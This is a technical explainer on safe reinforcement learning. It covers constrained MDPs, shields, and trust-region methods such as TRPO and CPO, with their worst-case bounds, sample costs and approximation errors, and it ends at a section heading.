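# Trust regions and shields in safe policy optimisation: guarantees, sample cost and approximation error

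## Constrained learning problems and two kinds of safe set

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. Nothing in this procedure keeps the agent from harmful behaviour while it learns, and an agent that earns a high reward at the end of training may still behave harmfully. Safe policy optimisation is the branch of reinforcement learning that develops methods for raising the reward while keeping some measure of harm within a limit.

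Trust regions and shields are two of the main tools of safe policy optimisation. A trust region limits how far one training update may change the agent's behaviour, so that predictions about the new behaviour stay accurate. A shield sits between the agent and the environment and removes or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. Both can come with mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees are about different objects, and an agent can satisfy one while failing the other.

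### States, policies and advantage

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At every time step the environment is in some state $s$, such as the position and speed of a robot. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$ and returns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

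Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define as a discounted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\,\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

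The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. Suppose a robot at a junction can expect a return of 10 on average, and 12 if it turns left. Turning left then has an advantage of +2, and a learning algorithm should make left turns more likely. The advantage in any state averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

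### Adding a cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $C$ next to the reward. The expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with costs in place of rewards, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the cost limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, value function and advantage function. A positive cost advantage means that an action has a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state.

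In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons for setting a limit on a separate cost instead of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. First, a designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, a fixed penalty takes no account of what happens during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. A limit states the requirement directly, but it still depends on having the right cost function, and critics object that this only moves the specification problem elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions, and conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a person" will carry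 over from task to task better than a reward does.

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Large or continuous problems are harder because the algorithm has to estimate both reward and cost from experience. Researchers mostly compare methods for such problems on Safety Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023), a suite of simulated tasks that extends Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym. Its robots range from a point that turns and drives to a four-legged walker. They navigate to goals, push boxes or press buttons among hazards, or run under a speed limit. In the original Safety Gym, each time step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 by default, so the customary limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

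### Safe policies and safe states

The safe policy set, $\{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}$, contains every policy whose expected cost is within the limit $d$. Constrained trust-region methods are designed to keep each new policy in this set.

A shield keeps an agent within a set of safe states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article, illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. Cells occupied by a building are unsafe because entering one is a crash. Some empty cells are also dangerous because no action there rules out a crash. In one, the drone can fly north or east, and the wind may carry it into a building either way. The remaining states make up the safe state set, from which the agent can avoid a crash whatever the wind does. Every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the agent inside it, and the shield permits only such actions. Computing the set requires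 a model of the environment.

A policy in the safe policy set can still enter states outside the safe state set. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its goal through a corridor or, faster, along the edge of a loading dock, where it slips and falls in one trip out of 20. A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Without discounting, always taking the edge has an expected cost of 0.05, so that policy is in the safe policy set. The edge is outside the safe state set because the robot could fall from there whatever it does. A shield based on the safe state set would stop the robot from stepping onto the edge, so it would have to take the corridor.

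Whether an agent that never leaves the safe state set also satisfies the cost constraint depends on what the cost measures. If only forbidden states carry a cost, its cost is zero. But if the cost is battery drain, a shield against falls does not limit it.

An average limit does say something about the chance of a violation, provided it is low enough. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the link:

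$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe state in the episode}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits to unsafe states}].$$

The probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of visits caps the chance of a violation at 5% per episode. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the same idea into a cost function. To keep the chance of a violation below $\delta$ over time steps 0 to $T$, it assigns a cost of $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each safe one, with a cost limit of zero. Without discounting, the costs of an episode add up to the number of unsafe visits minus $\delta$, so a policy within the limit makes at most $\delta$ unsafe visits on average. With discounting,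 the guarantee is looser, but the difference shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and then stays there for 50 steps makes 0.5 unsafe visits on average, so it fails the condition for $\delta = 0.05$ even though its chance of a violation is only 1%.

The gap between averages and single episodes also appears in trained agents. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with deterministic physics. Those trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the trust-region algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, met the cost limit on average by prioritising the task from some starting positions and safety from others. As a result, costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes exceeded the limit. Sootla and colleagues'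 method adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs down, and applies a heavy penalty once the budget is gone. The resulting policies stayed within the budget in every test episode of a simpler pendulum task, but exceeded it in a few Safety Gym episodes.

### Safe when, and how safe

The double-pendulum results are about policies after training, and Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address violations during training. Whether this matters depends on where training takes place. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) assume a simulator or a controlled setting, where a crash does no harm, and consider only the final policy. Ray and colleagues expected that the limits of simulators would push more training into the real world, where every exploratory mistake matters. According to Wachi and colleagues, algorithms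 that limit cumulative cost are usually designed for safety after convergence, while those designed to guarantee safety during training as well typically constrain every step. Per-step constraints are harder to learn, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says that designers often enforce them with an external mechanism such as a safety filter. A shield is one such mechanism and can act both during and after training.

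The size of the limit matters as much as the timing. A positive limit suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as wear on a machine, but is a poor fit when a single violation is catastrophic. For those cases, Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero. Costs are never negative in their formulation, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. This connects the two safe sets, because a policy with zero expected cost almost surely never visits a state from which no policy could rule out a violation.

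A policy trained with a limit of zero can still violate the constraint. In Wagner and colleagues' tests on a Safety Gymnasium task where a point robot drives to goals among dense hazards, CPO with a zero limit completed 86% of episodes without a violation. Its average reward was negative, so it had more or less stopped driving to the goals. When the limit was loosened to 15, the existing methods used up the extra allowance on the easier tasks and gained little reward. On the harder tasks, they gained a modest amount of reward but were clearly less safe.

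### Where the data come from

On-policy methods update the current policy with data that this same policy has just gathered, then discard most of it and collect more. Wagner and colleagues, for instance, gathered 20,000 new environment steps for each of 1,000 updates. Off-policy methods also learn from data gathered by older policies, so they can reuse each step. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares two common safe-learning baselines, saying that the on-policy one updates more stably but needs more samples, while the off-policy one is more sample-efficient but has biased value estimates.

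At every update, an on-policy method should check that the new policy meets the cost limit before adopting it, but all its data come from the old policy. Achiam and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation, which here means estimating the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, is known to be hard. They instead use a surrogate estimate that is accurate as long as the two policies are close, and the trust region keeps them close.

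### The Lagrangian baseline

Trust regions and shields are both usually compared with the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and learns the penalty weight $\lambda$ alongside the policy. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the weight rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall once the policy is safely under it. Because the weight accumulates past errors, it reacts late. The policy may exceed the limit for some time before the penalty is large enough to correct it, and the penalty then stays high after it is no longer needed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these swings and damped them by letting the weight respond also to the current error and its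 rate of change. The problem persists, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for it. With a limit of zero, the weight can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. The method is still not a weak baseline, and Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that it did better than CPO on Safety Gym. A Lagrangian method can settle on a safe policy, but in its standard form it gives no bound on violations during training.

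### Measuring reward and safety

Two of the usual measures of a policy at one moment are its average return and average cost per episode. A third is the fraction of episodes without any violation, which Wagner and colleagues call the safety probability. It shows how often violations occur, which the average cost does not. If nine episodes in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 200, the average cost is 20, which is under a limit of 25, but the safety probability is only 90%.

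Safety over a whole training run needs a measure of its own. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, use the cost regret, which for a single cost is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr),$$

where $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{K-1}$ are the successive policies of the run. Only the excess over the limit counts, so a cautious stretch cannot pay for a reckless one. Take a run of 100 updates in which the cost alternates between 15 and 35 under a limit of 25. Its average cost is exactly 25 and its last policy may look perfectly safe, but its cost regret is 500. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of environment steps, because it counts every unsafe event; they conceded that it cannot tell such a swinging run from a steady one. Cost regret has a blind spot too. It works with expected costs, and a policy that meets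 the limit on average adds nothing to it, however bad its worst episodes are.

How safe a method appears depends on the measure used. Milosevic and colleagues trained ten algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each. One was a Lagrangian version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO builds. It counted as safe by final cost, but its cost regret was notably higher than that of the other methods that ended up safe, because its cost swung back and forth across the limit during training.

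Such comparisons hold only for a given amount of experience, which researchers count in environment steps, each a single action by the agent. Milosevic and colleagues stopped each run at 10 million steps, and Wagner and colleagues trained for 20 million. A method is sample-efficient if it needs few steps to reach a given level of reward and safety.

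## How a trust region bounds the error of a policy update

Data from an old policy can be used to predict the cost of a similar new policy, because similar policies lead to similar states. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that action values measured under one policy are then a good guide to the performance of the other. Trust-region theory bounds the prediction error in terms of how far the new policy is from the old one.

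### The performance-difference identity

The theory starts from an exact formula, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the difference in expected cost is

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $A_C^\pi$ is the cost advantage under the old policy, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of time that the new policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the new policy acts and we record, at every step, how much costlier its action is than the old policy's average in that state. The discounted sum of these amounts is, on average, the difference in cost between the two policies. This holds because an advantage is the expected cost of the step plus the discounted value of the next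 state, minus the value of the current one. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the values cancel in pairs, which leaves the new policy's total cost minus the old policy's expected cost from the starting state.

The difficulty is $d^{\pi'}$, because nobody knows which states the new policy will visit until it has run. The surrogate puts the old policy's state distribution in its place:

$$L_C(\pi') = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

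The actions in the old data also come from the old policy, but weighting each one by the ratio $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$ corrects for that. With exact advantages, the surrogate's only remaining error is therefore in how often each state occurs.

Suppose a robot first decides whether to enter a corridor and then, inside it, whether to drive fast. Driving fast incurs a cost of 1. Under the old policy it does each with probability 0.1, so the expected cost without discounting is 0.01. The new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, and the true expected cost rises to 0.04. The surrogate gives 0.03 because it counts the extra trips into the corridor at the old rate of fast driving, and the extra fast driving at the old rate of entry, but omits the extra fast driving on the extra trips. This omitted term is the product of the two changes in probability, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If each probability had risen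 only to 0.15, the error would have been a quarter as large.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives the same explanation for the general case. The surrogate accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one, but not for later departures. The error therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the change in policy when the two policies are close.

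### From state distributions to average KL divergence

The true difference and the surrogate average the same quantity, the new policy's mean cost advantage in each state, over two different state distributions. Achiam and colleagues begin by bounding the gap between them:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \bigl|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\bigr|, \qquad \epsilon = \max_s\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)]\bigr|.$$

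The sum still contains the unknown $d^{\pi'}$. They remove it by showing that state distributions can differ only as much as the policies do:

$$\sum_s \bigl|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\bigr| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\bigl[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\bigr].$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, which equals the amount of probability moved from some actions to others. The average on the right is over states that the old policy visits, so the existing data are enough to estimate it. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can change the agent's state at every later step.

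Trust-region methods usually limit the KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation by $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so if the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. At $\delta = 0.01$ this bound is about 0.07, so a policy that chose left and right equally often could move to choosing left 57% of the time.

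In its idealised form, CPO picks a new policy for which the current cost plus the surrogate change is within the limit $d$. (How it finds one is a separate problem.) Adding the largest possible error gives the worst case after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The developer chooses the trust-region size $\delta$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The remaining quantity, $\epsilon$, is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. It therefore depends on a policy that does not exist before the update and on states that the data may not contain.

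If some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint, the excess does not accumulate across updates, because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost. The corresponding bound on reward is weaker because it limits the loss relative to the previous policy, so losses from a run of bad updates could in principle add up.

### The bound in numbers

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The extra term is

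$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ whatever the agent does, so a guarantee that it will stay below $d + 1{,}400$ adds no information. Reducing the extra term to 1 with $\epsilon$ unchanged would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, which is two million times smaller.

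Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$ in their experiments, with cost limits from 0.1 to 10. With these values and $\epsilon = 1$, the extra term is about 5,600. Yet on the two tasks with the simplest robot, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, so the actual errors must have been far smaller than the worst case. One possible reason is that the proof allows for every displaced step to land the agent where the new policy's cost advantage is highest, and for the displacement never to wear off, whereas a robot that drifts slightly off course usually comes back.

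Holding $\epsilon$ at 1 while $\delta$ shrinks is also pessimistic, since $\epsilon$ is zero when the policy does not change. But a limit on the average KL divergence does not force $\epsilon$ to shrink. A state visited on one step in a thousand can have a KL divergence of 10 and add only 0.01 to the average. This is a weakness for safety, because dangerous states are often rare.

Achiam and colleagues describe an update that guarantees every new policy satisfies the original constraint, provided the first one does. It adds the error term to the surrogate cost before comparing the total with the limit. They used a trust region instead because this update's steps would be too small in practice. The theory explains why the surrogate works near the old policy, why average KL divergence is a sensible thing to limit, and why long horizons make updates riskier, but it does not guarantee that the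 constraint holds at the step sizes people use.

### Trust Region Policy Optimization

CPO inherited this gap from TRPO. Kakade and Langford's guarantee covered only new policies that mix the old policy with another one, which is unwieldy for neural networks. Schulman and colleagues extended it to arbitrary stochastic policies. For reward, with $L$ the surrogate change, their bound is

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + L(\pi') - C\max_s D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')[s], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

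where $\epsilon$ is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update never makes the policy worse. Keeping the old policy makes the right-hand side exactly $J(\pi)$, so the maximum is at least $J(\pi)$, and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that maximum. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the penalty coefficient $C$ is 39,600. If the KL divergence is 0.01 in the state where the policy changes most, the penalty is 396, far more than the total discounted return of 100 from one unit of reward per step.

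Schulman and colleagues wrote that this penalty coefficient leads to "prohibitively small steps", and found it hard to choose a smaller one reliably. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. It limits the average over visited states, because limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state. The theory also assumes that the advantages are exact, but in practice they are noisy estimates.

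The experiments suggest that these changes did little harm to learning. With $\delta = 0.01$ throughout, TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient, a related method with a fixed penalty coefficient, never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, even after a search over step sizes. Limiting the maximum KL divergence instead of the average was feasible only for balancing a pole on a cart, where learning was somewhat slower but behaviour was similar. One small task is weak evidence that the average is a good substitute for the maximum, and the experiments measured reward, not safety.

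*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later gave a theoretical basis for using the average divergence by deriving a bound with it in place of the maximum. This bound gives a worst case for each TRPO update, and the CPO bound has the same form. In its practical form, TRPO therefore guarantees a limit on how much reward one update can lose. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2022) call this approximate policy improvement in *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse*.

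### What a smaller trust region costs

Shrinking $\delta$ makes the surrogate more accurate, but training then takes more updates, each with fresh data. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance that the network's weights move, so dividing $\delta$ by 100 shortens each step by a factor of 10. If the weights have to move the same total distance, training takes about ten times as many updates.

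| KL limit $\delta$ | Extra cost allowed by the bound ($\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1$) | Updates needed, relative to $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1,400 | 1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 140 | 10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 14 | 100 |
| $5\times10^{-9}$ | 1 | 1,400 |

The last column is a rough estimate of scale, because it assumes that training follows a straight line, which it does not. At $\delta = 5\times10^{-9}$, a run like those of Wagner and colleagues would take about 28 billion environment steps instead of 20 million.

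*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same trade-off for a different algorithm. With a small enough trust region, the policy can recover safety after several bad updates in a row. But the permitted size shrinks faster than the number of bad updates grows, and a smaller region requires more training steps and samples. The paper therefore uses a region that allows recovery from only one or two bad updates.

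Reusing data from earlier policies can also reduce the number of new samples needed. Queeney and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows samples from several recent policies. The penalty then depends on the new policy's distance from all of those policies, including the distance already covered since the oldest one. Each update must therefore be smaller than in the on-policy case, though it draws on more data. They show how to choose the mixture of old data so that the benefit of the extra data outweighs the smaller updates, and they test this on 28 simulated control tasks. The method still needs the current policy's advantages, which must be estimated from other policies' data. The bound also still contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so reusing data does not make the guarantee any less vacuous.

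### Attempts at a tighter bound

That factor accounts for most of the bound's looseness. In *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, Dai and Gluzman (2021) point out that the bound becomes infinitely loose as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though TRPO and related methods work best with $\gamma$ close to 1. They replace one of the two factors $1/(1-\gamma)$ with a coefficient $\tau$, which measures how strongly the long-run state distribution responds to a change in policy. In the example above, the extra term becomes about $14\tau$. If the next state doesn't depend on the current one, $\tau$ is 1 and the extra term is 14, which is small enough to be informative when the maximum is 100. But $\tau$ can approach 100 when mistakes have very long-lasting consequences, and the new bound is then no better than the original.

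Dai and Gluzman also prove that $\tau$ is the smallest coefficient that can work at this point in the derivation, so any further improvement has to come from another step. The coefficient is hard to use in practice because it depends on the new policy and has to be known or bounded. One of their upper bounds on $\tau$ grows with the number of states, so it is useless for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

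The same idea allows guarantees without discounting. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) uses Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a state drawn from its long-run distribution. When this constant is small, small policy changes have little effect on how much time the agent spends in each state. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, extends this kind of analysis to problems with limits on average cost.

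More recent bounds cover language models, where a policy produces a text token by token and receives one reward at the end. The usual bound is undefined at $\gamma = 1$, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the discount factor with the number of steps $T$. One of its bounds still grows roughly with $T^2$. The other uses the total variation summed over the steps and is tighter for long texts.

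*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the growth to $T^{3/2}$, and in another version to $T$. The first improvement comes from reordering the proof. The older proof sums the total variation at each step, so its bound on the shift in states after $t$ steps grows with $t$. The new proof sums the KL divergences first and applies Pinsker's inequality once to the total, so the bound grows only with $\sqrt{t}$.

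For a text of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most $10^{-4}$ at each token, the classical error bound is 1,677, although the reward is at most 1. Li and colleagues reduce it to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional information about total variation. They call the result non-vacuous, which seems generous, because the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than four times the largest possible reward before the bound guaranteed any improvement. For a shorter task of 100 steps with TRPO's usual limit of 0.01 and the same maximum reward, their $T^{3/2}$ formula gives about 13, compared with 99 for the classical bound. Their formula requires the KL limit to hold in every reachable state, and they prove that no limit on the average KL divergence can ensure this.

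*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) avoids the horizon factor differently. Its worst-case violation depends on the curvature of the cost between the old and new network weights, which may well be small but is unknown before the step is taken. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's analysis to a different kind of constraint but still has the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and notes that its bound loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match.

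## Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

The worst-case bound for CPO assumes that each update finds the policy with the highest surrogate reward among all policies in the trust region that satisfy the surrogate cost constraint. Finding that policy exactly is impractical when policies are neural networks. The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017 instead solves a simpler geometric problem and checks the answer against the data.

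### One iteration

The current policy $\pi_k$ first acts in the environment, for 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the 2017 experiments. From these trajectories, CPO estimates four quantities:

- $g$, the gradient of the surrogate reward with respect to the network's weights
- $b$, the gradient of the surrogate cost
- $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$, the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit (negative if the policy is under it)
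- $H$, the curvature of the average KL divergence, a matrix that determines how fast the divergence grows as the weights move in each direction.

For small changes, reward and cost are roughly linear in the weights. The KL divergence is roughly quadratic, because both its value and its gradient are zero at the current policy. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta \le \delta.$$

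The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the cost limit is a plane that may cut through it. CPO solves for the point inside the ellipsoid, on the safe side of the plane, that lies furthest in the direction of $g$.

A policy network has thousands of weights, but this problem has an equivalent dual problem with only one unknown per constraint: $\lambda$ for the trust region and $\nu$ for the cost limit. Once these are known, the step is

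$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

The number $\nu$ works as a price on cost, and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. With a single cost there is a closed formula. Write $q = g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r = g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s = b^\top H^{-1}b$. If the best step lies on the plane,

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda c}{s}.$$

If the best step in the ellipsoid satisfies the limit, $\nu$ is zero and the update is the same as TRPO's. The multiplier $\nu$ has the same role as the penalty weight in the Lagrangian method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so errors in earlier values do not carry over.

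The formulas contain $H^{-1}$, which takes too much computation to find directly. The humanoid policy in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 weights, so its $H$ had about 80 million entries. Like TRPO, CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by $H$. Software can compute these products without storing $H$.

The proposed step may still break the constraints, so CPO finishes with a line search. The version in the OmniSafe library (2023) tries the full step first, then shortens it by 20% at a time. It accepts the first step that keeps the average KL divergence within $\delta$ and the surrogate cost within the remaining allowance, without lowering the surrogate reward. If the policy is already over the limit, the surrogate reward may fall but the surrogate cost must not rise. After 20 failed attempts, when the step has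 shrunk to about 1% of its original length, the policy stays as it was.

### The recovery step

A bad update can leave the policy so far over the limit that no point in the trust region satisfies the linear cost constraint. This is the case when $c > 0$ and $c^2/s > 2\delta$. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the predicted cost the most. A line search follows here too. Achiam and colleagues used this formula for a single constraint, which is all their experiments had.

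### An example with two weights

Suppose a policy has only two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.005$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.1. Let $g = (3, 4)$ and $b = (0, 10)$, so both weights affect the reward but only the second affects the cost. The cost limit is 25.

| Current cost | $c$ | Situation | Step $\Delta$ | Predicted cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
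| 23 | −2 | Limit inactive | (0.06, 0.08) | 23.8 | +0.50 |
| 24.4 | −0.6 | Limit active | (0.08, 0.06) | 25 | +0.48 |
| 25.6 | +0.6 | Over the limit, feasible | (0.08, −0.06) | 25 | 0 |
| 28 | +3 | Infeasible, recovery | (0, −0.1) | 27 | −0.40 |

At a cost of 23, the step points along $g$, because even the largest possible increase in cost, $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, would leave the policy under the limit. At 24.4, the same step would raise the cost to 25.2, which is over the limit, so CPO moves the first weight more and the second weight less, and loses very little reward. In this second case, the formulas give $\lambda = 37.5$ and $\nu = 0.175$.

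At a cost of 25.6, the policy is over the limit, but one update can still bring it back within the limit. At 28, the best possible step lowers the cost by only 1, so recovery needs at least three updates. That step leaves the first weight unchanged, even though moving it would raise the reward without raising the cost.

The recovery formula continuously extends the ordinary solution. As the current cost rises from 25.6 to 26, the feasible part of the circle shrinks to the single point (0, −0.1), which is also the recovery step.

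### Where the approximations enter

Each shortcut in the practical algorithm introduces an error, and CPO has some response to each.

| Approximation | Possible error | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate uses the old policy's states | It misses changes in how often each state occurs | The trust region keeps the policies close |
| Reward and cost are linear in the weights | Predictions are wrong for longer steps | The line search recomputes both surrogates |
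| The KL divergence is quadratic | The step may leave the trust region | The line search recomputes the divergence |
| Samples are finite | $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ are noisy | Large batches and a safety margin in the cost |
| Conjugate gradients are inexact | The step has the wrong direction or length | The line search can shorten the step but not turn it |

The line search is a limited check because it evaluates only the surrogate cost, not the new policy's true cost, and it uses the same batch of data as the step. If that batch contains too few accidents, both the step and the check will rely on an underestimate of the cost. In the extreme case, the batch contains no sign that any action affects the cost, so $b$ is practically zero. OmniSafe's version then takes a plain TRPO step if the policy is under the limit.

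*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) compared CPO with and without the line search. Without it, rewards varied more, especially for a point robot on the Circle task described below, but CPO reached policies within the limit slightly faster. The paper's explanation is that the line search usually makes steps smaller. The line search is therefore better described as a stabiliser than as the source of CPO's safety.

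Noise in the cost gradient also caused problems in the original experiments. For the ant and humanoid robots, one way of estimating cost advantages made $b$ much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps, probably because an inflated $b$ makes a small correction look sufficient when the policy is over the limit. Achiam and colleagues solved the problem by giving less weight to costs further in the future and relying more on a learned value function. They found the setting by trial and error.

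Their safety margin is a change to the cost itself, which they call cost shaping. CPO constrains

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \alpha\,p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a weight. A small neural network makes the estimate and trains on new data at every iteration. Suppose a robot is three steps from a forbidden area and has a 40% chance of entering it. The original cost of that state is 0, but with $\alpha = 1$ the shaped cost is 0.4. The agent thus receives a signal before an accident happens, which also helps when accidents are rare.

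Because a probability cannot be negative, $C^+$ is never below $C$, so a policy whose true expected $C^+$ is within the limit also satisfies the original constraint. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but the size of the margin is then arbitrary, and a predictor that always outputs zero gives no margin.

It is unclear how large the remaining error can get. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the difference between CPO's original problem and its simplified version has not been analysed theoretically. According to *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the difference is more serious in large and complex control systems. In that paper's tests with a simulated ant, CPO significantly exceeded the limit. But so did a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which has no linear cost constraint, so the simplification cannot be the whole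 explanation. *CSPO* (2026) still lists sensitivity to approximation errors and heavy computation as weaknesses of trust-region methods.

### The 2017 experiments

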